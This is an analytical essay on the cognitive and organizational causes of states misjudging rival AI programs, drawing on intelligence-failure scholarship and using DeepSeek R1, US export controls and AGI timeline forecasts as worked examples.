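# Why states misjudge rival AI programs: cognitive and organizational causes

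## What counts as misjudging a rival's AI program?

Governments have always had to estimate the strength and plans of foreign rivals from incomplete evidence, and those estimates now include artificial intelligence (AI). A rival AI program is the AI work of another country that an assessor is judging, whether the state, private companies or both do it. Officials base export controls, research budgets and safety rules partly on what they believe a rival can do, and a government that feared a rival's breakthrough enough might consider sabotage or force.

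Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters outsiders can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind, though estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Regulators have tried to define the category by the amount of computation used in training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a 2023 order by President Biden that required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule lapsed when the order was revoked in January 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Its definition is even looser, and Kreps, Brundage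 and colleagues (2025) each chose their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modeled on the wartime Manhattan Project to race for AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Such a proposal makes sense only if one has some view of how close the rival is to AGI and what it would do after achieving it.

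Many people hold such views, and they work from different information. In Washington, the assessors include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests American and foreign models. Presidents and legislators form their own judgments, with advice from AI companies and think tanks. In Beijing, the party leadership can draw on the Ministry of State Security, military research institutes, state-linked think tanks and Chinese companies, but outsiders see little of what these organizations write. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders and intelligence services in the same state tend to focus on different signals of an adversary's intentions, partly because of personal bias and partly because of organizational interests and routines.

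The systematic study of such errors began with another political scientist, Robert Jervis. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) observed that historians had discussed misperception in particular episodes, but students of international relations had mostly ignored it. He offered general hypotheses, the first of which was that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold. *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* credits his scholarship with founding or setting the standard for central lines of research in international security.

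### Four separate judgments

An estimate of a rival's AI program includes judgments about what the rival can do now, how fast it is improving, what it intends, and what its success would mean. An assessor can get one of these right and another wrong.

Even a rival's present capability is hard to judge. Outsiders can run an open-weight model, but not one that a company has kept to itself. Sarah Kreps, in her paper for the Kreps and colleagues volume, points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count because progress sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A rival may also bluff. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries might then spend heavily to copy abilities nobody has.

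Assessors can judge a rival's current level correctly and still badly misjudge its pace. Economic forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated growth, even though they could see the present level well enough. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, recall that few macroeconomic forecasters in 1980 foresaw three decades of extraordinary Chinese growth, and few in 1990 foresaw two decades of Japanese stagnation.

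Evidence about intentions is thinner. Jervis defined a state's intention as how it expects to act across a wide range of future circumstances, and added that a state may not itself know how it would act. Intentions are even harder to judge in AI because companies do much of the leading work, and their aims and timetables can differ from their government's. Uncertainty about intentions also contributes to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. If one state builds a large computing center to keep up, a rival may think it was built to dominate, and the rival's response can start a spiral in which each side answers the other's defensive steps with similar ones.

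The remaining judgment is about what would follow if a rival reached AGI first. James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, doubts that AGI would let any state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs matter regardless, because fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically unrealistic. So two governments with identical information about a rival's models may still disagree about how dangerous those models are.

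### Evidence, outcome and hindsight

A misperception is a judgment of a rival that departs from what the evidence available at the time supported, regardless of what happened later. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company will match the best American model within a year, and the company does. The analyst may have made no mistake, because events that deserve a 20 percent estimate happen one time in five. A long record of estimates is better evidence of misjudgment than a single outcome. If ten unrelated events each received a 20 percent estimate and all ten happened, something was wrong with the estimates, because accurate ones would produce that result only about one time in ten million.

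A correct judgment can also come from poor reasoning. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis found little difference between his method and that of the politicians who wanted to appease Germany. Like Neville Chamberlain, Churchill fitted each ambiguous fact to the view he already held, rather than testing each Nazi action against the appeasers' explanation.

After studying two American intelligence failures for the government, Jervis (2010) distinguished two senses of failure in *Why Intelligence Fails*: an estimate that later facts contradict, and an estimate that falls short of what good work could have produced. The belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had active weapons programs clearly failed in the first sense. Jervis also found real errors of analysis, but he argued that at several points the analysts' inferences made more sense of the information than the alternatives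 that proved true. In his view, correcting the errors would have made the analysts less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion, so their misperception lay mainly in their overconfidence.

This standard makes misperception hard to prove, because evidence about a rival nearly always permits several readings. Jervis compared the problem to seeing with one eye. A golf ball close by and a basketball far away can form the same image on the retina, and nobody would call the wrong guess a distortion. A judgment counts as a misperception when it falls outside the range the evidence allowed, or when the assessor states it with more certainty than the evidence supported. Failing to gather evidence that a government could have gathered is a separate error of collection.

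Hindsight makes the test harder to apply. In a chapter of a book published by the CIA (1999), the analyst Richards Heuer describes experiments on this effect. Subjects read 150 words about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the likelihood of four possible endings. Those who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked to judge what the same 150 words implied, gave it 57.2 percent. Subjects told of other endings, true or false, shifted in the same way. Across six such experiments with 547 subjects, people rated the outcome they were told as roughly twice as likely as they otherwise would have. Asking them to answer as if they did not know the ending made little difference.

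The size of that effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce the founding 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. One, with 890 participants, found a clear, medium-sized effect, and the other two found none. Fischhoff's subjects were students, and Heuer described the results of his small trial with working analysts as not clear-cut. The bias is a reason to distrust reviews written after the event, but the "roughly twice" figure is too exact to apply to intelligence agencies.

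Heuer's remedy is for a reviewer to ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. After a Chinese company has surprised Washington with a strong model, for example, the reviewer would ask whether the information available beforehand would have explained a weak one equally well. If so, it did not justify confidence in either outcome.

Official reviews only partly show whether an assessment was a misjudgment. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how the office of the US Director of National Intelligence grades a random sample of analyses each year, from 0 to 3, on sourcing, argument, treatment of uncertainty and other standards. The office leaves out the one standard on accuracy because accuracy is so hard to determine. British reviewers faced this difficulty in 1951, when they went back over 36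 assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as correct, 3 as wrong and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect." All three errors concerned China. The reviewers admitted that some of the wording had been vague enough to leave a wide margin of error, and the assessments had missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South altogether. An estimate of a rival's AI program that gives no date or probability will be just as hard to score.

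### False alarms and missed threats

Outcomes still matter for policy, since a government bears the consequences of a wrong estimate even if its analysts reasoned carefully. The table compares the judged threat with the real one. It is a simplification, because threats vary in degree and each of the four judgments can be wrong independently of the others.

| | The threat is grave | The threat is slight |
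|---|---|---|
| **Assessor judges it grave** | Justified warning: defenses and controls have time to work | False alarm: money and talent go to a needless race, developers cut safety testing short, export controls cost sales for little gain, and the rival may answer in kind |
| **Assessor judges it slight** | Missed threat: model weights stay poorly guarded, cyber and biological defenses come late, and controls arrive after the rival has what it needs | Justified calm: attention and money stay free for other dangers |

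The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recounts two false alarms that look alike in the table but differ under the definition of misperception. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and in 1944 the project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, but the article judges the scientists right to press ahead that year, given how little they knew. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap." A 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four such missiles, against about forty American ones. The case for calling this a misperception is much stronger, because the Army and Navy had dissented and been sidelined.

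An agency that tries harder to avoid missing threats will tend to raise more false alarms, because some harmless cases look dangerous and some dangerous ones look harmless. Tetlock and Mellers take this reasoning from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick a signal out of noise. If two forecasters are equally skilled, the one who warns at the first faint sign will catch nearly every real threat but raise many false alarms, while the one who waits for strong signs will raise few false alarms but miss many threats. Either forecaster needs better evidence or better analysis to catch more threats with fewer false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers suspect that public blame pushes agencies from one approach to the other, as when critics attacked them for drawing too few connections between pieces of evidence before September 11, 2001, and then for drawing too many over Iraq.

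The probability at which a state should act on a possible threat depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). An official who thinks a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm should act at any probability above 10 percent, while one who thinks they are equally harmful should act only above 50 percent. These officials can accept the same 20 percent estimate and choose opposite policies without either misperceiving the threat. But an official who accepts that estimate and reports 60 percent to get action is engaging in threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports.

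### Three families of error

Ordinary errors in thinking don't require a motive. People with nothing at stake still interpret new facts in light of what they already expect, and the subjects in the hindsight experiments had no reputation to protect.

Wishes and fears work differently, by changing how much proof a person demands. Tetlock and Mellers describe partisans who ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Jervis warned against seeing this everywhere. In 1961, for example, American officials' theory that communist governments are unpopular would have led them to misread the political climate in Cuba even without wishful thinking. He suggested watching for beliefs that have no logical connection but all favor the same policy. In Finland in 1939, people who thought that granting the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also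 tended to think that Moscow would back down if refused. An American official today who believes that China is close to AGI, that AGI would be decisive and that racing doesn't reduce safety should be suspicious that all three beliefs favor racing, though each might be true.

Organizations can make errors that none of their members share. Their staff decide what information to collect, which reports go to superiors and whose doubts reach the final draft. Jervis noted that the CIA had come to see espionage and covert action as very important in the Cold War, and that the agency would have lost its special place in government if that view had been false.

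The same wrong estimate can have any of three causes. Suppose an agency puts a Chinese company much closer to the frontier than the evidence supports. Its analysts may have extrapolated from the last surprise, its director may dread being surprised again, or its budget may depend on the threat. Training analysts to consider alternative hypotheses could help with the first cause but would do little about the budget incentive.

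### Why some failure is unavoidable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the intelligence scholar Richard Betts (1978) made the classic argument that reform can never eliminate such errors, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and reforms decay. He blamed major failures mostly on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and less on analysts who overlook data. He also argued that the usual remedies create new problems. Those he called impractical or mixed blessings included appointed devil's advocates and worst-case analysis, which bases estimates on the most dangerous plausible reading of the evidence. He later compared intelligence work to Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's pieces (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2007).

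In his notes, Betts describes a false alarm that contributed to a later failure to heed a correct warning. In May 1973 the Israeli command rated an Arab attack more likely than it would in October, but no attack came. The false alarm hurt the chief of staff David Elazar's standing with his colleagues, and he could not persuade them in October, when he was right. Betts also describes a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and claimed to have been wrong only twice. That was an excellent score, even though the two errors were the world wars.

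A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a state cancels an attack because its target was forewarned, the warning looks false. In AI, an estimate that a rival will soon catch up may lead to export controls that slow the rival, and critics may then cite the slower progress as proof that the estimate was exaggerated.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, restates Betts's position as a paradox in which accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet major failures still happen. Reformers keep working because each inquiry finds a signal that someone ignored. But inquiries study failures, and Jervis cautions that they cannot establish causes without successes for comparison. Analysts may ignore stray signals just as often when their judgments turn out to be right. Betts's position also doesn't imply that the rate of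 failure is fixed. Tetlock and Mellers point out that nobody knows how far intelligence agencies fall short of the best possible forecasting, because the agencies have not kept records of how accurate their forecasts were.

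## How do existing beliefs shape the reading of unclear evidence?

Jervis's first hypothesis was that people tend to fit new facts to what they already believe, which psychologists call cognitive consistency. He argued that an existing theory influences people more when the new information is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. His second hypothesis was that officials and scholars more often hold on to a view too long than drop it too easily.

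Robert Jervis hypothesized that people can more easily fit contradictory information into their existing beliefs when it arrives bit by bit. Each piece conflicts only slightly with what they believe, so they can overlook it or treat it as an exception. The same information arriving all at once is more likely to make them reconsider. Most news about a rival AI program comes in small pieces, such as a chip purchase, a job advertisement or a test score.

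Jervis developed these ideas in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and added that people resist new information more when they are committed to the established view. According to *Book review* on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the book also claims that people rarely examine their basic beliefs until shocks and unpleasant choices make them do so.

Some of this resistance is reasonable. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought Westerners were illogical to distrust whatever the Soviet Union praised. Jervis replied that anyone who believes a state is aggressive has a logical reason to suspect its moves. Similarly, an official with good grounds to think that Beijing wants military superiority through AI is justified in examining a new Chinese supercomputer more closely.

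### How first impressions persist

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote from 1978 to 1986 to explain psychological research to CIA analysts. In the chapter *Perception*, he argues that expectations form quickly and resist change, partly because people need much less information to form an impression than to abandon it.

One of his main pieces of evidence is a 1964 experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, described in *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Participants watched eight color slides of ordinary subjects come slowly into focus. The experimenters used three levels of initial blur and let the focus improve over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. They stopped at a predetermined point short of full focus and asked what the picture showed. People who had started with a blurrier image were less likely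 to identify it, although the final image was just as clear.

A 1991 study casts doubt on Bruner and Potter's explanation that people form an early guess and keep it until something obviously contradicts it. The researchers told some participants after each view whether their guess was right, which should have freed them from wrong guesses, but the delay in recognizing the picture did not shrink significantly. Rohrlich and colleagues think the early mistake lies in how people group the shapes. In one earlier study, viewers who took a puppy's shadow for part of its body guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Rejecting one of those guesses doesn't help much if the next one rests on the same false outline.

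Something similar could happen to an analyst who has decided that a Chinese AI company is an arm of the state. After learning that the army does not control the company, the analyst may look for links to the security ministry without asking whether the company might be acting for itself. This is only an analogy, because the experiments tested vision over seconds and minutes, and Heuer himself left open whether the results can be generalized to intelligence work.

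The American review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which Heuer quotes, provides more direct evidence. By their own accounts, analysts had often hastily compared each day's material with the previous day's and produced reports "in 'assembly line fashion'," without systematically considering the accumulated evidence. Heuer also blames deadlines, because demand for interpretation peaks within two or three days of an event, before much information is available. Once analysts have put their first answer in writing, they and their agency have an interest in defending it.

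### Telling a reasonable prior from a biased reading

Suppose two analysts are judging whether a rival government is running a secret project to build AGI. One initially puts the probability at 60 percent and the other at 5 percent. Both estimates may be defensible, for example because the analysts disagree about how near AGI is. They then learn of a large, heavily guarded computing center. Such a site is twice as likely if the project exists as if it does not.

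Bayes's rule gives the correct response: each analyst should convert the starting probability into odds and double them. The believer's odds in favor rise from 3:2 to 3:1, and the sceptic's rise from 1:19 to 2:19.

| | Before the evidence | Correct reading | Biased reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believer** | 60% | 75% | 86%, from treating the evidence as four times as likely |
| **Sceptic** | 5% | About 10% | 5%, from discarding the evidence |

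The analysts still disagree after reading the evidence correctly, and the gap between them grows from 55 to about 65 percentage points. So a widening disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is biased. Analysts go wrong when they let their conclusion determine how much weight they give the evidence. The believer gives the site a weight of four because it looks like part of a project the believer already assumes exists, while the sceptic gives it no weight because the sceptic assumes there is no such project.

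A believer can also reach 86 percent by counting the same clue twice, since doubling the odds twice multiplies them by four. This could happen if a newspaper story and an intelligence report both came from the same satellite photograph. Jervis warned that events often give less independent support to a belief than its holder thinks.

The sceptic's mistake gets worse over time. Five independent clues of the same strength should raise the sceptic's estimate from 5 percent to about 63 percent. A sceptic who dismisses each one as too weak to matter will still be at 5 percent after all five. This is the danger in Jervis's third hypothesis, and it is why Heuer recommended that analysts periodically re-examine important questions from the ground up.

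### When the same evidence fits several explanations

Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation shouldn't change anyone's mind, however striking it is. Much of the visible evidence about AI is nearly this ambiguous. The same chips can run a trading system, a scientific model or a military planning tool, and a photograph of the building that houses them won't show which one they are running.

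DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised Washington in 2025, was founded by a hedge fund whose earlier chip purchases had several possible explanations. By mid-2022 the fund, High-Flyer, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centers and bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned as many A100s, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An outsider might have explained the purchases as finance, research or cover for a state program, and a computing center's use can change without any visible change to the building. High-Flyer did use AI for trading, but in 2023 it founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI and backed it with its own computing power.

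When a facility's purpose is unclear, analysts may judge it by what they know about its owners. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a study of Chinese data centers by Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project. One of the centers, underwater off Hainan, supported chat assistants that could handle about 7,000 conversations per second. The newspaper nevertheless presented the study as detailing military ambitions, and the study stressed that the center's main backers had ties to military, defense and government bodies.

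Those ties are weaker evidence of a military purpose if they are also common among civilian projects. Suppose every military data center in China has backers with such ties, but so do nine in ten civilian ones. The ties would then multiply the odds of a military purpose by only about 1.1, so an analyst who had put the probability at 5 percent should raise it to about 5.5 percent.

Evidence is more useful when one explanation predicts it and the others do not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state-led AGI effort would need to do. That isn't conclusive, because a government could postpone the step or conceal part of it. But it is stronger evidence against a large state project than one more data center is for one.

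Model releases are just as ambiguous. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. Heim and Huang wrote in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* that the timing was "clearly intended" to shake public confidence in American leadership. They compared it to a product launch by the Chinese company Huawei while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. They may be right, but DeepSeek may also have released the model when it was ready. Jervis's ninth hypothesis is that people see the behavior of others as more centralized and coordinated than it is, partly because they see the final decision and not the bargaining and accidents behind it.

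### Three readings of DeepSeek R1

R1 set off an argument about American export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The first rules left a gap that let Nvidia sell China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek reported using H800s to train V3, the model from which it built R1, and V3's final training run cost an estimated $5.6 million.

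Expectations shaped even the initial surprise at DeepSeek's R1. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI recalled that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared five months later, so the estimate was accurate. But OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese, she said in remarks quoted by The Washington Times.

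Some commentators saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Nine days after the release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls, meant to slow Chinese AI, "may actually be accelerating it," because "Scarcity fosters innovation." It predicted that other Chinese companies would also find ways to do more with fewer chips, and that China would inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips, giving it both the hardware and the efficient methods.

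In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, drew the opposite conclusion. DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of chips, including weaker ones that the rules allowed. Amodei argued that this showed the controls were "actually working and adapting," because if they were not, the company would probably have owned only the best chips. He predicted that the gap in computing power would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centers. He also thought that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would soon end.

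The third reading was that the controls had come too late to affect R1. Heim and Huang wrote that real restrictions began only in October 2023 and "haven't yet had time to bite." They expected the real test when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centers. CSIS likewise attributed much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effects of the flawed 2022 rules. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) argued that DeepSeek would have had more trouble if the Commerce Department had acted sooner.

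R1 alone could do little to settle this dispute, because all three readings were consistent with a strong Chinese model in January 2025. If the controls had failed, such a model was to be expected. If they had come too late, DeepSeek could have trained it on chips it had bought legally. Amodei thought the controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, so R1 was compatible with his reading too. R1 was strong evidence against the belief that the 2022 rules would keep Chinese companies far from the frontier, but none of these authors was defending that belief.

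The facts about DeepSeek's hardware were also unclear enough that prior beliefs could shape how people read them. Amodei said in interviews that the company owned 50,000 H100s, then corrected this to a reported mixture of three chip types. Heim and Huang cited reports of 50,000 H800s. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls, but explained that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it.

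People also used R1 to support their views on other policies. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump was right to rescind President Biden's AI order. Trump had done so the day R1 came out. The model could show that competition was close, but not that the order had held American companies back.

Later evidence favors the third reading on computing power. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 21 months after R1, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs." DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. It is still unknown whether those chips can train a frontier model. According to *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business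 site Huxiu, they are adequate for running models, but no answer on frontier training is expected before 2027.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, writes that Chinese companies' models have stayed close to the American frontier for two years, usually three to six months behind. That counts against Amodei's expectation that few companies would be able to keep making good reasoning models. It also fits *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), which describes Chinese developers adapting to higher costs through efficient, open models.

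Scarcity was only one reason Chinese developers kept up. Parekh attributes their closeness to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs as training data. In November 2026, Washington and the American companies acted against all three. Parekh put the American lead at nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave nine months as the possible upper limit. The measures were only weeks old, so these figures are of little use yet for judging their effect.

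The claim that export controls sped up Chinese AI is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Many of its techniques suit chips with slow connections, which suggests the restrictions influenced its methods. But Heim and Huang argue that DeepSeek probably needed a lot of computing power to develop those techniques by trial and error, and they quote Liang as saying the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips."

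### Why prior beliefs are necessary, and how to check them

Nobody can read evidence without some theory, because people need one to decide which facts matter. In Jervis's example from the Cuban missile crisis, several Soviet ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo that was probably missiles. Jervis thought that only someone trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this.

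Setting aside a fact that doesn't fit existing beliefs can also be sensible. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande recorded a star that seemed to have moved, assumed he had made an error, and missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis doesn't blame him much, since scientists who revised a successful theory after every odd observation would make no progress. Intelligence analysts have another reason for caution, because a rival may have planted the surprising fact to deceive them.

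This defense covers people who would change their minds given enough evidence. To distinguish them from people who would not, Jervis proposed that decision-makers write down in advance what would count for and against their theories. He acknowledged that this takes a lot of knowledge, and that most scholars of international relations could not say precisely what their own theories predicted.

The R1 dispute was specific enough for each side to say in advance what evidence would lower its confidence. In January 2025, a supporter of the export controls could have promised to become less confident if Chinese models were still within six months of the frontier in mid-2026. A critic could have promised the same if DeepSeek still could not get enough chips by that fall. Based on the accounts of Parekh and of Shan and Patel, both would have had to lower their confidence somewhat.

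## Why do views about AGI lead to different estimates of the same threat?

Much of the disagreement over the danger of a rival AI program comes from different expectations of AI itself. One official may think AGI will arrive within a few years and let its first owner dominate the world. Another may expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

A simple calculation shows how much these expectations matter. Suppose both officials want to estimate the chance that a rival will race for AGI and that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that other states can no longer resist. They can multiply the chance that AGI is near, the chance that the rival makes a full push for it if it is near, and the chance that reaching it first is decisive. The numbers here are invented.

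| | AGI is near | Rival makes a full push | Arriving first is decisive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarmed official** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| **Sceptical official** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| **Ratio** | 7 | 2 | 5 | 70 |

The officials' estimates differ seventyfold, though neither has secret information the other lacks. In their estimates, only the chance of a full push is a judgment about the rival. If a spy settled that question for both officials, their estimates would still differ thirty-fivefold. A complete estimate would also include the chance that the rival wins the race, which would lower both estimates.

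The three probabilities are not independent, because a state that believes AGI is near and decisive is more likely to push for it. Suppose the sceptic thinks a full push is 30 percent likely if AGI is near, but only 2 percent likely otherwise. The overall chance of a push is then about 5 percent. A sceptic who multiplied by that 5 percent instead of the 30 percent would get about a sixth of the correct answer. The mistake is easy to make, because a rival's behavior today mostly shows what it does while its leaders think AGI is far off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but its leaders could change their minds if their expectations changed.

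### How near is AGI?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

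Their main evidence was a study of the American company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account that appeared within two days of the forecast, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

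None of this evidence was about China, but an official who read it and raised the chance that AGI is near from 0.3 to 0.6 would have to double the estimated threat from Beijing. That would be reasonable if AGI really were nearer, but the estimate of the threat is then at least as uncertain as the forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed repeatedly during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast barely changed in August, then changed sharply in November.

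Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. For comparison, 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

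These forecasts reach people who make policy toward China. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and Vice President JD Vance has indicated that he read AI 2027. The critique *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* observes that readers broadly took the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China. The scenario's authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

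### Would arriving first be decisive?

The argument that AGI could give a state a decisive advantage depends on AI improving AI, which could make a small lead grow quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Some analysts fear that a state with such a lead could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defense.

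People responsible for nuclear weapons take the risk seriously. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that current American defense programs cannot by themselves protect the country against AI-enabled threats. But AI could undermine existing defenses without giving the first state to reach AGI a lasting advantage.

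*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, but rejects the idea that having it would automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with its other options. The paper lists five ways AGI could shift power, including loss of control, which could harm the state that developed AGI first.

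A lead may also be hard to keep. James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would soon erase any advantage. Lifland and colleagues themselves think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

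A different objection is that the pace of change depends more on institutions than on capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The same reasoning applies to weapons. Five years' worth of new designs gives a state little advantage until it has built and tested the weapons and trained people to use them, and a rival can use that time to catch up. So a person can accept that AGI is near and still put the chance that arriving first is decisive at 0.1.

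Nobody can test these arguments directly, because no state has yet had sole possession of AGI. That makes the chance of a decisive advantage the hardest of the three numbers to correct with evidence.

### What each view leads analysts to watch

According to Transformer, influential officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the winner lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first, and they tried to do this mainly by restricting China's access to chips. An analyst who shares those beliefs will watch for large training runs, smuggled chips and companies that suddenly stop publishing.

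Several of President Trump's officials believed the opposite. Before the November forecasts, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." This is the diffusion view, in which the winner is the country whose AI the most people and businesses use. An analyst who holds this view will watch factories, export orders and technical standards.

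The two views can give the same fact opposite meanings.

| | If AGI is near and decisive | If diffusion decides the contest |
|---|---|---|
| **A Chinese company buys advanced American chips** | It gains ground in the race | It stays dependent on American technology |
| **A Chinese company publishes its model's weights** | It gives away part of any lead | It wins users from American companies |
| **Chinese factories adopt AI quickly** | This matters little in the short run | China is moving ahead |
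| **Policy that follows** | Restrict chips and guard model weights | Sell American AI abroad and speed up its use at home |

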